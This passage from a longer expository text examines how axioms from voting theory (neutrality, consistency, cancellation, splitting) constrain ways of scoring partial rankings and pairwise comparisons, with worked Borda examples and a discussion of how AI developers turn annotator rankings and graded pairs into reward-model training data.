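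Endriss and Fioravanti state the theorem for partial orders, which are transitive. Kruger and Terzopoulou's version covers a larger set of ballots that includes every partial order, but a theorem about a large set of ballots can fail for a smaller one. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is an example. If voters can submit any ranking, only a dictatorship both lets every alternative win and never rewards lying, but if all rankings follow a single left-to-right scale, choosing the median voter's favourite also does both. Endriss and Fioravanti therefore checked the proof and found that it uses only renamed copies of ballots. Renaming a partial order gives another partial order, so the proof still holds.

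That check also works for other sets of ballots closed under renaming. In *Collective Decisions with Incomplete Individual Opinions*, Terzopoulou (2021) notes that the result covers top-truncated ballots and ballots with ties, and that, like Young's theorem, it requires an unlimited supply of voters. Chebotarev and Shamis list an earlier, related result for ballots with ties, by Fine and Fine, that derives points from neutrality, continuity and several other conditions.

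Two alternatives are in the same "position" here if some renaming swaps them and leaves the ballot unchanged. If a ballot ranks only A above B and C above D, then A and C are in the same position, because swapping A with C and B with D leaves the ballot unchanged, so A and C must get the same number of points. If a ballot ranks only A above B, then C and D share a position that is neither above nor below A or B. A rule may give C and D more points than A, fewer than B, or anything in between.

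Judged ties and refusals to compare can count as different shapes if the form records them separately. If Ruth could mark C and D either as equal or as impossible to compare, a rule could give them more points in one case than in the other.

### How many numbers are left to choose

Adding ten points to every answer on Omar's ballot does not change the winner, because all the totals rise by ten. Multiplying the points on his ballot alone by ten can change the winner, because his opinion then counts for more against Tessa's and Ruth's. Kruger and Terzopoulou state that two sets of points always give the same winners if and only if one can be obtained from the other by multiplying every score on every ballot by the same positive number and then adding a constant to all the scores on each ballot. The constant may differ between ballots, but ballots with the same shape must receive the same constant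 to keep the rule positional.

This lets us count the choices that the axioms leave open. A shape with $k$ different positions has $k-1$ free numbers, since we can set the points for one position to zero. The total is the sum of $k-1$ over all shapes, minus one for the common scale.

Partial orders on three alternatives have five shapes. A blank ballot has one position, so it contributes nothing. A single comparison has three positions (the winner, the loser and the alternative left out) and contributes two numbers. The shapes with one alternative above two others and with two alternatives above one contribute one number each. A full ranking contributes two. The total is six, or five after subtracting one for the scale. The sixteen shapes on four alternatives contribute 31 numbers, or 30 after the same subtraction.

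| Ballots that voters may cast | Free numbers with three alternatives | Free numbers with four alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Full rankings | 1 | 2 |
| Top-truncated orders | 2 | 5 |
| Weak orders | 3 | 11 |
| Partial orders | 5 | 30 |

The later rows include the ballots from the earlier ones. If ballots need not be transitive, a ballot on three alternatives can take a sixth shape, in which A beats B and B beats C but the voter doesn't compare A with C. This shape has three positions, so the total for three alternatives rises from five to seven.

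The jumper ballots are all top-truncated, and a scoring rule for such ballots has five free numbers. Choosing the Borda rule for full rankings fixes two of them. The other three are how far Omar's favourite leads the rest, and how far Ruth's first and second choices lead her unranked pair. The three conventions for unranked answers, which produced three different sets of winners, give Omar's favourite a lead of 3, 1 and 2 points respectively. All three satisfy the four axioms, so the axioms can't determine which is right.

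Kruger and Terzopoulou's own examples show how different the permitted rules can be.

- **Domination scoring** gives an alternative one point for each alternative it beats on the ballot.
- **Cumulative scoring** gives nothing to an alternative that beats no others. Any other alternative gets one point plus the points of all the alternatives it beats.
- **Veto scoring** gives one point to each alternative that beats at least one other.
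- **Stepwise scoring** draws the ballot as a diagram with a line between each compared pair. Alternatives that lie on a common loop of lines get equal points. Otherwise, the winner of a comparison gets one point more than the loser.

With full rankings, domination scoring is the Borda rule, veto scoring is a vote against one's last choice, and stepwise scoring always declares a tie. Applied to the ballots of Tessa, Omar and Ruth, the four rules give these totals:

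| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domination | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Cumulative | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | C |
| Veto | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | A and B |
| Stepwise | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | B |

Cumulative scoring gives Tessa's favourite 4 points and Omar's only 1, because Tessa ranked more answers. Stepwise scoring ignores Tessa's and Ruth's ballots because all four answers lie on loops in both, so Omar's ballot alone determines the result. The four axioms allow this, though few people would want a rule that discards the most informative ballots.

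A developer who mixes full rankings with single comparisons faces the same gap. Suppose some annotators rank A ≻ B ≻ C, which gives A a one-point lead over B under the Borda rule, and others report only that B is better than A. If a comparison adds $t$ points to its winner and subtracts $t$ from its loser, it gives B a lead of $2t$. With $t=0.5$, one comparison cancels A's lead from one ranking. With $t=0.01$, it takes fifty comparisons, and with $t=5$, one comparison outweighs nine rankings. Continuity guarantees only that enough rankings would outweigh the comparisons.

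Further axioms can narrow the set of possible rules. In a setting close to Myerson's, *Approval voting without ballot restrictions* uses consistency and two other axioms to single out the rules that turn each ballot into a set of endorsements and elect whoever has the most. But the four axioms in Young's theorem narrow the choice of rules much less for partial ballots than for full rankings.

### When every ballot is a single comparison

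The theorem is still informative for pairwise comparisons, the case that matters most for reward modelling. Suppose there are at least three responses, and each ballot ranks only one response above one other. Renaming the responses turns any such ballot into any other, so all the ballots have the same shape, as full rankings do.

That shape has three positions. The responses that the ballot doesn't mention are interchangeable, so they must get equal points, and one can set their points to zero. Let the winner of the comparison get $a$ points and the loser $b$. By neutrality, the same $a$ and $b$ apply to every pair. If response $x$ has won $W(x)$ comparisons and lost $L(x)$, its total is therefore

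$$a\,W(x)+b\,L(x).$$

Only the ratio of $a$ to $b$ and their signs matter, so the rule has one free parameter regardless of the number of responses. The rules of this form are exactly those that satisfy the axioms.

This excludes some natural ideas, such as giving more credit for beating an excellent response than for beating a terrible one, or choosing the response that won the largest share of its comparisons. In the following example, annotators compare A and B only with C, and each entry shows wins, losses and the share won.

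| Comparisons | A | B | C | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 1–0 (100%) | 4–1 (80%) | 1–5 (17%) | A |
| Second batch | 3–2 (60%) | 1–1 (50%) | 3–4 (43%) | A |
| Both | 4–2 (67%) | 5–2 (71%) | 4–9 (31%) | B |

A comes first in each batch, but B comes first when the developer merges the batches, which violates consistency. This happens because most of B's comparisons were in the batch where C did badly, while most of A's were in the batch where C did better. Whether this is a flaw in win rates or in the axiom depends partly on why some responses were compared more often than others.

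The remaining free number can decide the winner. Suppose A has won 6 comparisons and lost 4, D has won 2 and lost none, and B and C have each won 2 and lost 4. Give each win 1 point and subtract $t$ points for each loss. A gets $6-4t$ and D gets 2, so A wins if $t$ is between 0 and 1, and D wins if $t$ is above 1. At $t=1$ the score is net wins, and A and D tie. The axioms also allow a negative $t$, which gives a response points for every comparison, even one it loses.

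If every response takes part in the same number of comparisons, $n$, the choice of points for a win, $a$, and a loss, $b$, no longer matters much. A response with $W(x)$ wins has $n-W(x)$ losses, so its total is $(a-b)W(x)+bn$, and the response with the most wins comes first as long as $a>b$. Chebotarev and Shamis list a later theorem of Young's that, in this balanced case, neutrality, consistency and the condition that a unanimous favourite must win are enough to single out the Borda rule, which here chooses the response with the most wins.

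Letting annotators also declare a tie adds a second shape and one more free number, $c$, the points each tied response gets relative to the responses left out. Counting a tie as half a win and half a loss sets $c$ to $(a+b)/2$, while discarding it sets $c$ to zero. Under net wins, the two conventions give the same result because half a win and half a loss cancel. Under a rule that counts only wins, each tied response gets half a point if the tie is counted and nothing if it is discarded, so a response with many ties can win under one convention and lose under the other.

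## Which further axioms would settle how to score a partial ranking?

The four basic axioms don't determine how many points each alternative should get from a partial ballot, so a definite answer requires another axiom. The best-known candidate is cancellation, which Young used in 1974 to single out the Borda rule for full rankings. On partial ballots, it leads to scoring each alternative by its net wins, the number of alternatives it beats on the ballot minus the number that beat it. Other axioms lead to other scores, and some of them are little more than descriptions of those scores.

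### Cancellation on full rankings

Young's 1974 theorem keeps neutrality and consistency and adds two axioms. Faithfulness means that when only one person votes, that person's first choice wins. Cancellation means that if, for every pair of alternatives, as many voters prefer one as the other, then all the alternatives tie. The Borda rule is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* (Brandl and Peters, 2019) reports that Young used cancellation again in 1975 to distinguish the Borda rule from the other scoring rules.

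Suppose one person ranks A ≻ B ≻ C and another ranks C ≻ B ≻ A. Every pair splits 1–1, so the cancellation axiom requires all three to tie. If first, second and third place earn 1, $t$ and 0 points, A and C get 1 point each and B gets $2t$. All three tie only if $t=1/2$, which is the Borda rule.

Consistency and cancellation together imply that only majority margins can affect who wins. Take two profiles $P$ and $Q$ with the same margins, and let $R$ be the ballots of $P$ reversed. Every pair is tied in both $P+R$ and $Q+R$, so by cancellation each produces a complete tie. By consistency, adding a complete tie to a profile doesn't change its winners. $P+Q+R$ therefore has the same winners as $P$ and as $Q$, so $P$ and $Q$ have the same winners. Margins don't depend on who cast which ballot, so Young did not need to assume anonymity.

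The rest of the argument reduces margins to net wins. Let $M(a,b)$ be the number of voters who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the number who prefer $b$ to $a$, and let $\beta(a)=\sum_b M(a,b)$ be $a$'s net wins. Then

$$M(a,b)=\frac{\beta(a)-\beta(b)}{m}+C(a,b),$$

where the numbers $C(a,b)$ add up to zero for each alternative. Margins like these are combinations of cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A by equal amounts. Neutrality and cancellation make each cycle a complete tie, so we can drop them all, and only the net wins remain. Faithfulness then ensures that the highest score wins and not the lowest.

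On full rankings, the Borda rule's results can be computed from either of two summaries of a profile. One is how often each alternative holds each position, which is all that any scoring rule uses. The other is the set of pairwise margins, which is all that any rule satisfying consistency and cancellation uses. *Voting, the symmetric group, and representation theory* (2007) notes that the Borda rule and its reverse are the only nontrivial positional rules whose results can be computed from pairwise tallies.

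People can accept cancellation without favouring the Borda rule, because it does not mention points and Copeland's rule also satisfies it. But some people will reject it. In the two-ballot example, B is second on both ballots, while A and C are each first on one and last on the other. Cancellation requires a three-way tie here, which someone who thinks a compromise is better or worse than a divisive favourite will not want.

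### One comparison, two natural scores

Cancellation needs no rewording for partial ballots, because it mentions only pairs. A voter who doesn't compare A with B counts for neither side. *A Borda count for partially ordered ballots* (Cullinan, Hsiao and Polett, 2014) introduced the partial Borda count, which scores each alternative by its net wins. Terzopoulou and Endriss point out that its characterisation relies on Young's four axioms from 1974. Nitzan and Rubinstein's *A further characterization of Borda ranking method* had already extended the Borda result to ballots that compare every pair but may not be transitive.

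The rule for full rankings determines how to score a single comparison. Suppose there are three alternatives and two people each report only A ≻ B. A leads B by two votes, and C is level with both. The full rankings A ≻ B ≻ C and C ≻ A ≻ B produce the same margins, so under cancellation they must have the same effect as the two reports. On a centred Borda scale, where first, second and third place earn 1, 0 and −1, A gets 1 point in total from those rankings, B gets −1 and C gets 0. Each comparison therefore gives +1/2 to A and −1/2 to B, which is half their net wins.

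Another natural method is to treat the ballot as an unfinished ranking and average the Borda scores over every way of finishing it. There are three ways to add C to A ≻ B:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C ≻ A ≻ B | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| A ≻ C ≻ B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A ≻ B ≻ C | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average over the three | 2/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Half of net wins | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

The difference comes from the middle ranking, where C sits between A and B and A leads B by two points instead of one. Averaging therefore gives A a lead of 4/3 for the comparison, while net wins give A a lead of 1. If four people report only A ≻ B and five rank B ≻ A ≻ C, B wins under net wins by 3 points to 2, but A wins under averaging by 8/3 to 7/3.

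Averaging over completions is also a positional scoring rule, so it satisfies the four basic axioms, but it violates cancellation. Suppose one person ranks B ≻ A ≻ C and three others report A ≻ B, C ≻ B and C ≻ A. Each pair is tied 1–1. Under averaging, C still wins with 1/3 of a point, ahead of A with 0 and B with −1/3, because the three separate comparisons outweigh the one ranking that contains their opposites.

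The gap between the two methods grows with the number of alternatives. In a random completion of A ≻ B, each unmentioned alternative is equally likely to land above both, between them or below both. A's average score with $m$ alternatives is therefore $(m+1)/6$ on the centred scale, or 2 points when $m = 11$, while half its net wins is always 1/2. Under averaging, adding responses that nobody has looked at thus gives every comparison more weight relative to one step of a full ranking.

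The better method depends on why comparisons with C are missing. If the annotator has an opinion about C that the developer hasn't collected, averaging estimates it by assuming that all completions of the ranking are equally likely. If the annotator has considered C and cannot compare it with the others, there is no hidden ranking to estimate, and net wins at least count only what the annotator reported.

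### Scoring the alternatives left at the bottom

The two methods agree on top-truncated ballots. The unranked alternatives are all at the bottom, and each is above any other in half of the possible completions, so their wins and losses against each other cancel out. For these ballots, the disagreement is about whether to use the averaged score at all.

Suppose a ballot ranks $k$ of the $m$ alternatives. Terzopoulou and Endriss study rules that give the ranked ones their usual Borda points and each unranked one the same number, $s$:

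$$(m-1,\ m-2,\ \dots,\ m-k,\ s,\ \dots,\ s),\qquad s<m-k.$$

They call these rules the Borda class. Three versions had already appeared in the literature and are the three conventions applied earlier to the jumper ballots.

| Rule | Points for an unranked alternative | What the score amounts to | Axiom that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Borda | $0$ | Wins | Bot-indifference |
| Optimistic Borda | $m-k-1$ | Minus losses | Dom-power |
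| Averaged Borda | $(m-k-1)/2$ | Wins minus losses | Full-cancellation |

On a full ranking, an answer's wins and losses always add up to $m-1$, so it doesn't matter which one we count. On a ballot with gaps, the sum can be smaller, so counting wins and counting losses can give different scores. In the jumper example, C has no wins on Omar's ballot or Ruth's, but it has one loss on Omar's and two on Ruth's. The table below splits each answer's total into the points from Tessa (C ≻ D ≻ A ≻ B), Omar (only B) and Ruth (A, then B), in that order.

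| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | B |
| Optimistic | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | A and C |
| Averaged | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 | 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 | A and B |

All three rules treat Omar as preferring B to the answers he left out. Without that assumption, his ballot contains no comparisons. For such cases, Terzopoulou and Endriss (2019) describe a "shortsighted" Borda rule, which gives an answer one point for each answer explicitly ranked below it. Omar's ballot then has no effect, and Ruth's gives A one point. C wins with 3 points, ahead of A and D with 2 each and B with none.

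Two axioms reduce the scoring rules on top-truncated ballots to the Borda class. Monotonicity requires that if a winner swaps places with an alternative ranked above it on some ballot, it becomes the only winner. Top-cancellation requires the rule to treat a set of alternatives alike if every ballot ranks them strictly and above all the rest, and every pair in the set is tied head to head. For example, Ruth's ballot and the full ranking B ≻ A ≻ C ≻ D both have A and B on top, in opposite orders, so A's lead on Ruth's ballot must equal B's one-point lead on the other. With four alternatives, this cuts the free numbers from five to two, which are the leads that Omar's favourite and Ruth's second choice have over the alternatives their ballots leave unranked.

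### Are the selecting axioms principles?

Bot-indifference is based on the idea that an unranked alternative's performance should not depend on how many others are also unranked. Suppose Omar adds A as his second choice, leaving only C and D unranked. As long as A doesn't win after the change, the axiom requires that C wins if and only if it won before. Pessimistic Borda satisfies this because C gets no points from Omar either way, whereas under optimistic Borda C drops from 2 points to 1.

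When Omar gives his opinion of A, he also expresses a preference for A over C. This is new evidence against C, although it does sound unfair for C to suffer from an opinion of A. Bot-indifference excludes this evidence because it doesn't let losses count against an alternative, which is very close to saying that unranked alternatives should get zero. Terzopoulou and Endriss arrive at the axiom by looking for a property that only the pessimistic scores have.

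Dom-power concerns the alternatives that a voter has already ranked. If Omar adds A below B, then B must win afterwards if and only if it won before. He already preferred B to A, so the addition doesn't change his support for B against any other alternative. But under pessimistic Borda, adding A raises its score from 0 points to 2 and reduces B's lead over it from 3 to 1. Optimistic Borda gives A 2 points both before and after the addition.

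Terzopoulou and Endriss base dom-power on the idea that a winner should break a tie with another winner only by gaining support against it. A further, practical argument for the axiom is that a rule that violates it can reward people for hiding their second choices. Under pessimistic Borda, B wins the jumper example with 5 points to A's 4. If Ruth, whose favourite is A, had left out B, A would have won with 4 points to B's 3. Under optimistic Borda, the same omission would have made C the only winner, with 7 points to A's 6, so A would no longer have shared the win.

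Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, cite an earlier proof that the modified Borda count, which is optimistic Borda with each ballot shifted by a constant, never rewards voters for ranking fewer candidates. *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (2014) reports that the treatment of unranked candidates can strongly affect how hard it is to compute a successful manipulation. These are good reasons to care about dom-power in a contested election, but they matter less for annotators who have no stake in which answer wins.

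Full-cancellation extends Young's cancellation axiom to partial rankings. Suppose Omar and a friend both name only B, and two other people rank A ≻ C ≻ D ≻ B and D ≻ C ≻ A ≻ B. Every pair is tied, 2–2 for pairs that include B and 1–1 for the rest, so the axiom requires all four answers to tie. The two full rankings give A, C and D 4 points each and B none, so B ties them only if it leads by 2 points on each ballot that names only B. Averaged Borda gives B that lead. Pessimistic Borda gives it a lead of 3, so B wins alone, and optimistic Borda gives it a lead of 1, so B comes last. Together with neutrality, consistency and monotonicity, full-cancellation implies anonymity, continuity and the rest of the Borda class axioms.

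This derivation assumes nothing about the points given to unranked alternatives, so full-cancellation is easier to defend as a principle than bot-indifference. Its weakness is that it treats a pair nobody compared the same as a pair on which people are evenly split. If one person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A and nobody mentions C, all three must tie, even though there is no evidence about C.

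### Equal totals and Condorcet losers

Fox and Bruyns favour averaged Borda for a different reason. They argue that it is undemocratic to count some voters more than others. In a five-candidate race where last place on a full ballot earns 1 point, a full ballot is worth 15 points in total. A ballot that ranks only three candidates is worth 6 under the modified Borda count, but 15 under averaged Borda.

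Equal totals are a poor measure of equal influence, because only the differences between scores within a ballot affect the winner. With four alternatives, Omar's ballot awards a total of 3 points under pessimistic Borda, 9 under optimistic Borda and 6 under averaged Borda. Adding 0.75 to each score under the pessimistic rule and subtracting 0.75 from each under the optimistic rule brings both totals to 6 without changing any result. The three rules differ in how far B leads the others, and a principle of equal totals does not determine whether that lead should be 3, 1 or 2.

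A more useful result of theirs is that averaged Borda never elects a Condorcet loser, an alternative that loses to every other one by majority vote. In outline, they replace each partial ballot with two full ones that list the unranked alternatives in opposite orders, and they count each ballot that was already full twice. This doubles all the totals and margins, so a Condorcet loser that won under averaged Borda would also win under the ordinary Borda rule, which is impossible.

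Pessimistic Borda can elect a Condorcet loser. In an example from Terzopoulou and Endriss, four of nine voters name only A. The other five rank all four candidates and put A last. Two of them submit B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A, and the other three submit C ≻ D ≻ B ≻ A, D ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and D ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A. A loses every pairwise contest 5–4 but wins with 12 points, while the others get 10 each. Fox and Bruyns give a similar example for the modified Borda count, with two ballots for A ≻ B ≻ C, two for A ≻ C ≻ B, five for B alone and five for C alone. A loses to both rivals 5–4 and still wins.

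With three alternatives, averaged Borda is the only rule in the Borda class that never elects a Condorcet loser. When a voter names only one alternative, averaged Borda gives it a lead of 1.5 points over each of the others. Suppose another rule gives a larger lead, and that $2p-1$ voters name only A, $p$ rank B ≻ C ≻ A and $p$ rank C ≻ B ≻ A. A loses to both B and C by one vote, but has the most points if $p$ is large enough. If a rule gives a smaller lead, a Condorcet loser wins in a large enough version of Fox and Bruyns's example. Requiring that a Condorcet loser never win therefore supports averaged Borda without assuming cancellation, and people could endorse this requirement without knowing about points.

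Those who dislike electing a majority's least favourite may also want to elect a majority's favourite, and averaged Borda doesn't guarantee that. Fox and Bruyns rescored 421 American ranked-choice elections, including the 2022 race for District 6 of the Alaska House. Sarah Vance had 4,960 of the 9,519 first places, about 52%, and 3,907 of those voters ranked nobody else. Applying the three rules to the ballots, with 2, 1 and 0 points for a full ranking, gives these totals:

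| Rule | Vance | Flora | Bryant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | **10,343** | 9,336 | 3,138 |
| Averaged | 11,259.5 | **11,352** | 5,945.5 |
| Optimistic | 12,176 | **13,368** | 8,753 |

Vance beats Louis Flora head to head and has a majority, but loses under two of the three rules because so many of Vance's supporters stopped after one name. Fox and Bruyns found that such failures were rare.

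### Ties inside the ranking

Weak orders can have ties anywhere, whereas top-truncated ballots leave alternatives unordered only at the bottom. Net wins treat a judged tie and a refusal to compare alike, since neither produces a win or a loss, but other scores can distinguish them. Suppose an alternative gets one point for every other alternative that the voter considers no better than it. If Omar judges the three answers below B to be equal, each gets two points for matching the other two, so B leads by 1. This is optimistic Borda. If he cannot compare them, they get no points and B leads by 3, which is pessimistic Borda.

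Ivanov (2021), in *The Borda Count with Weak Preference*, extends the Borda rule to ballots with ties and shows that the extended rule satisfies several axioms, including a new condition called Up-Down Symmetry and an adaptation of an axiom that Maskin proposes in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. Arrow's condition allows society's ordering of A and B to depend only on how each voter orders those two. Maskin argues that this is too strict because it ignores strength of preference. His axiom also lets the ordering depend on how many alternatives each voter places between A and B.

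Maskin's axiom has an independent rationale, but it admits just the kind of information that the Borda rule uses. It also assumes that the number of alternatives an annotator ranks between A and B indicates how strongly the annotator prefers one to the other. If a developer adds five nearly identical responses, an annotator may place all of them between A and B without preferring A to B any more strongly. Partial ballots create a further difficulty, because an annotator who reports only A ≻ B hasn't revealed how many alternatives belong between them. That number distinguishes the scores of 1/2 and 2/3 for a single comparison.

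Reversal symmetry narrows the choice of scores but doesn't settle it. The Borda rule has this property: if every voter reverses their ballot, the final ranking reverses too. Suppose one ballot puts A above a tied pair and another puts the same pair above A. Reversal symmetry requires A's lead on the first to equal its deficit on the second. Averaged Borda satisfies this because it makes both gaps 1.5. Counting only wins makes them 2 and 1, so it fails, as does counting only losses. A rule that made both gaps 5 would also satisfy reversal symmetry, so cancellation is needed to fix the size of the gap.

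### Points only for the top or the bottom

The Borda rule is only one way to score a full ranking, so a supporter of another rule needs other axioms. Endriss and Fioravanti aim to extend plurality to partial rankings. A partial ballot may have several top alternatives, meaning that nothing is ranked above them. A rule is in their Plurality Class if, on each ballot, all the other alternatives get the same score, no top alternative scores lower than they do, and at least one scores higher.

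For the phone user in Endriss and Fioravanti's earlier example, Instagram, Gmail and Uber are all at the top. The Uniform Plurality rule gives each of them one point. Another rule in the class gives a top alternative one point for each app it beats, so Instagram gets 2, Gmail 1 and Uber 0. To characterise the class, Endriss and Fioravanti add two conditions to the basic four. Partial faithfulness requires that when there is only one voter, the winners come from the top of that voter's ballot. T-congruity requires that if an alternative is losing, adding voters who don't have it at the top cannot make it win.

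The Borda rule violates T-congruity. Suppose two people rank A ≻ B ≻ C and one ranks B ≻ A ≻ C, so A leads B by 5 points to 4. Two more people then rank C ≻ B ≻ A. B now wins with 6 points, ahead of A with 5 and C with 4, although neither newcomer put B first. Endriss and Fioravanti interpret the newcomers as agreeing that B should lose. The newcomers might object that they ranked B above A, the previous winner. Only someone who already thinks second places should count for nothing is likely to accept T-congruity.

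Strong contraction singles out Uniform Plurality and is the most revealing of Endriss and Fioravanti's axioms. Under this axiom, if a voter's top set shrinks, a winning alternative may stop winning only if it dropped out of that set. Few would object to this as a condition on withdrawing support, but the formal condition also covers changes that leave the top set the same. No winner may then lose its place, however the rest of the ballot changes. Since the voter could also make the change in reverse, the winners must be exactly the same before and after. The axiom therefore implies Tops-Only, the property that nothing below the top of a ballot affects the result. Endriss and Fioravanti call Tops-Only a purely technical property with no direct normative appeal, but it is largely what narrows the choice to plurality.

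They also define an opposite Anti-Plurality Class, whose uniform rule subtracts a point from every alternative that beats nothing. When annotators report only single comparisons, the two uniform rules do the opposite of what their names suggest. If an annotator reports only A ≻ B, every response except B is at the top, so Uniform Plurality amounts to a vote against B, and the response with the fewest losses wins. Under Uniform Anti-Plurality, every response except A is at the bottom, so the response with the most wins is chosen. In the earlier example, where A had won 6 comparisons and lost 4, and D had won 2 and lost none, Uniform Plurality elects D and Uniform Anti-Plurality elects A.

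### Should people who rank more count for more?

The axioms so far mostly concern how to divide points within a ballot. In their 2019 paper, Terzopoulou and Endriss ask how much weight the whole ballot should have. In their rules, each comparison on a ballot has a weight that depends only on how many comparisons the ballot contains. When the aim is to choose one winner, an alternative earns that weight for every comparison it wins. The rules therefore assume from the start that losses don't lower an alternative's score, and the axioms determine only the weights.

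Restricted majoritarianism applies when voters compare A and B with each other but never with anything else. If more voters prefer A, the outcome must not favour B over A. Only equal weights always satisfy this axiom, so a comparison counts the same whether it comes from a long ballot or a short one.

The other axiom, splitting, leads to different weights. Suppose three annotators report A ≻ B, C ≻ D and E ≻ F respectively. These reports don't conflict, so the annotators could agree beforehand that each will report all three comparisons. Every comparison would then appear three times. Splitting requires that such a pact not change the outcome, so a comparison on a ballot of three must weigh a third as much as one on its own. In general, the weight must be inversely proportional to the ballot's length. Tessa's six comparisons would count for a sixth each, Ruth's five for a fifth and Omar's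 three for a third. The axiom has to be limited to pacts between people whose ballots are the same length, because no weights satisfy it for all pacts.

No weights satisfy both axioms. Suppose two annotators each report A ≻ B, C ≻ D and E ≻ F, and a third reports only B ≻ A. Annotators prefer A to B by 2 to 1, but the weights that splitting requires give A, C and E a total of 2/3 each and B a total of 1, so B wins.

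Both axioms express ideas about fairness, and neither refers to weights. Splitting is partly a defence against organised groups, which is a weak reason to adopt it when annotators work separately. It also prevents one person's influence from growing with the number of comparisons they submit, which may matter if a few annotators produce most of the data. Restricted majoritarianism ensures that a person's preference between two responses doesn't count for less because they also judged other responses. A developer who chooses how to weight comparisons in a reward model's loss has to decide between these two ideas of fairness.

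*Scoring indices, top-truncated preferences, and splitting invariance* by Kong and Peters (2023) proposes an axiom about splitting alternatives rather than groups of voters. If one alternative is split into several that were previously unranked, their total score should rise by the original's score, and no other alternative's score should change. Suppose the B on Omar's ballot and the B on Ruth's are actually different answers. If first place is worth 3 points, second place 2 and being unranked 0, the 5 points B had earned from them are divided into 3 for one answer and 2 for the other. Kong and Peters use the axiom to characterise a class of scoring methods based on weights. Unlike cancellation or majoritarianism, it is a condition on the scores themselves, so it doesn't help someone who cares only about which alternative wins.

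## How do developers turn partial rankings into training targets?

Most developers either split rankings into pairs or collect only pairs, and they usually discard ties. Researchers have proposed several ways to use ties, but their experiments mostly use simulated judgements.

### From rankings to pairs

OpenAI used rankings to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how labellers saw four to nine responses to each prompt, rated each from 1 to 7, and then ranked them all from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged labellers to tie responses of similar quality, so their rankings were weak orders.

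OpenAI then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $\binom{K}{2}=K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The loss for one prompt is

$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma(r_w-r_l),$$

where the sum runs over the pairs in which the labeller preferred response $w$ to response $l$.

When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each response could appear in up to $K-1$ separate updates. Processing all of a prompt's pairs together solved this and saved computing power, since the model had to score each response only once. Lambert adds that without the weight in front of the sum, prompts with more responses would dominate training. OpenAI's weights are the ones Terzopoulou and Endriss's splitting axiom requires, though OpenAI chose them for engineering reasons.

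OpenAI encouraged labellers to mark ties but then dropped the tied pairs, which makes the weight of a ballot with ties ambiguous. Suppose a labeller ranks four responses and ties two of them, leaving five of the six pairs. If each pair still weighs 1/6, the ballot counts for 5/6 of a strict ranking. If the developer gives each pair a weight of 1/5 instead, the ballot keeps its full weight, but each remaining comparison counts for more because the labeller tied another pair.

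Some such ties are closer to a refusal to compare than to a judgement of equal quality. OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations required labellers to mark a tie when two responses were similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, and they could not tell which would do more harm.

To reduce labeling costs, developers can ask annotators for only the best and worst responses. With four responses, this gives the preferred response in five of the six pairs, and with nine, in 15 of the 36. A developer who trains only on the best response against the worst uses only one of those pairs.

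### Graded pairs and several annotators

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that datasets may contain rankings or ratings, but that pairs remain common because they are simple and suit models like Bradley–Terry. Many developers also ask how strong each preference is. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, report that Meta collected four grades of preference for Llama 3, treated the top two as the same and discarded pairs with weaker grades.

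In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) present an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 pairs of responses, each rated by three to five annotators. Annotators choose a whole number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), or report that neither response is valid. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that the scale has no zero because they wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of staying neutral.

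For each pair, NVIDIA keeps the three annotations that agree most, discards the pair if these differ by more than two points, and otherwise rounds their average to a whole number. It does not train the reward model on pairs that average zero, which made up 22% of the 2024 dataset.

When three annotations remain, this procedure removes every pair on which the annotators disagree about the winner. Votes on opposite sides can be within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1, and any split among three such votes averages −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to zero. A 2–1 majority, which would decide an election, has no effect on this reward model. A tie in the dataset is therefore usually a split vote, and each annotator may have thought one of the responses was slightly better.

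The procedure can also make annotators appear to agree more than they did. If five annotators choose randomly between −1 and 1, at least three will match, and the pair will enter training as a unanimous slight preference. If the votes are −3, −3, 1, 1 and 1, the result is a slight preference for the second response, although the average of all five votes favours the first. In the 2024 dataset, weighted Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after processing. Part of that rise must come from selecting annotations because they agree.

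The number of near-ties may depend on who recruits the annotators. In the 2025 dataset, preferences cluster around zero for multilingual prompts, but around −2 and 2 for general, scientific and coding prompts. One company supplied the multilingual annotators and another supplied the rest. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the second company may have trained its annotators to make stronger judgements, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

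Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested two ways of using the strength of a preference, $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3. Margin Bradley–Terry, which Meta had introduced for Llama 2, subtracts $m$ from the reward gap, and scaled Bradley–Terry multiplies the loss by $m$:

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l-m)\qquad\text{and}\qquad -m\log\sigma(r_w-r_l).$$

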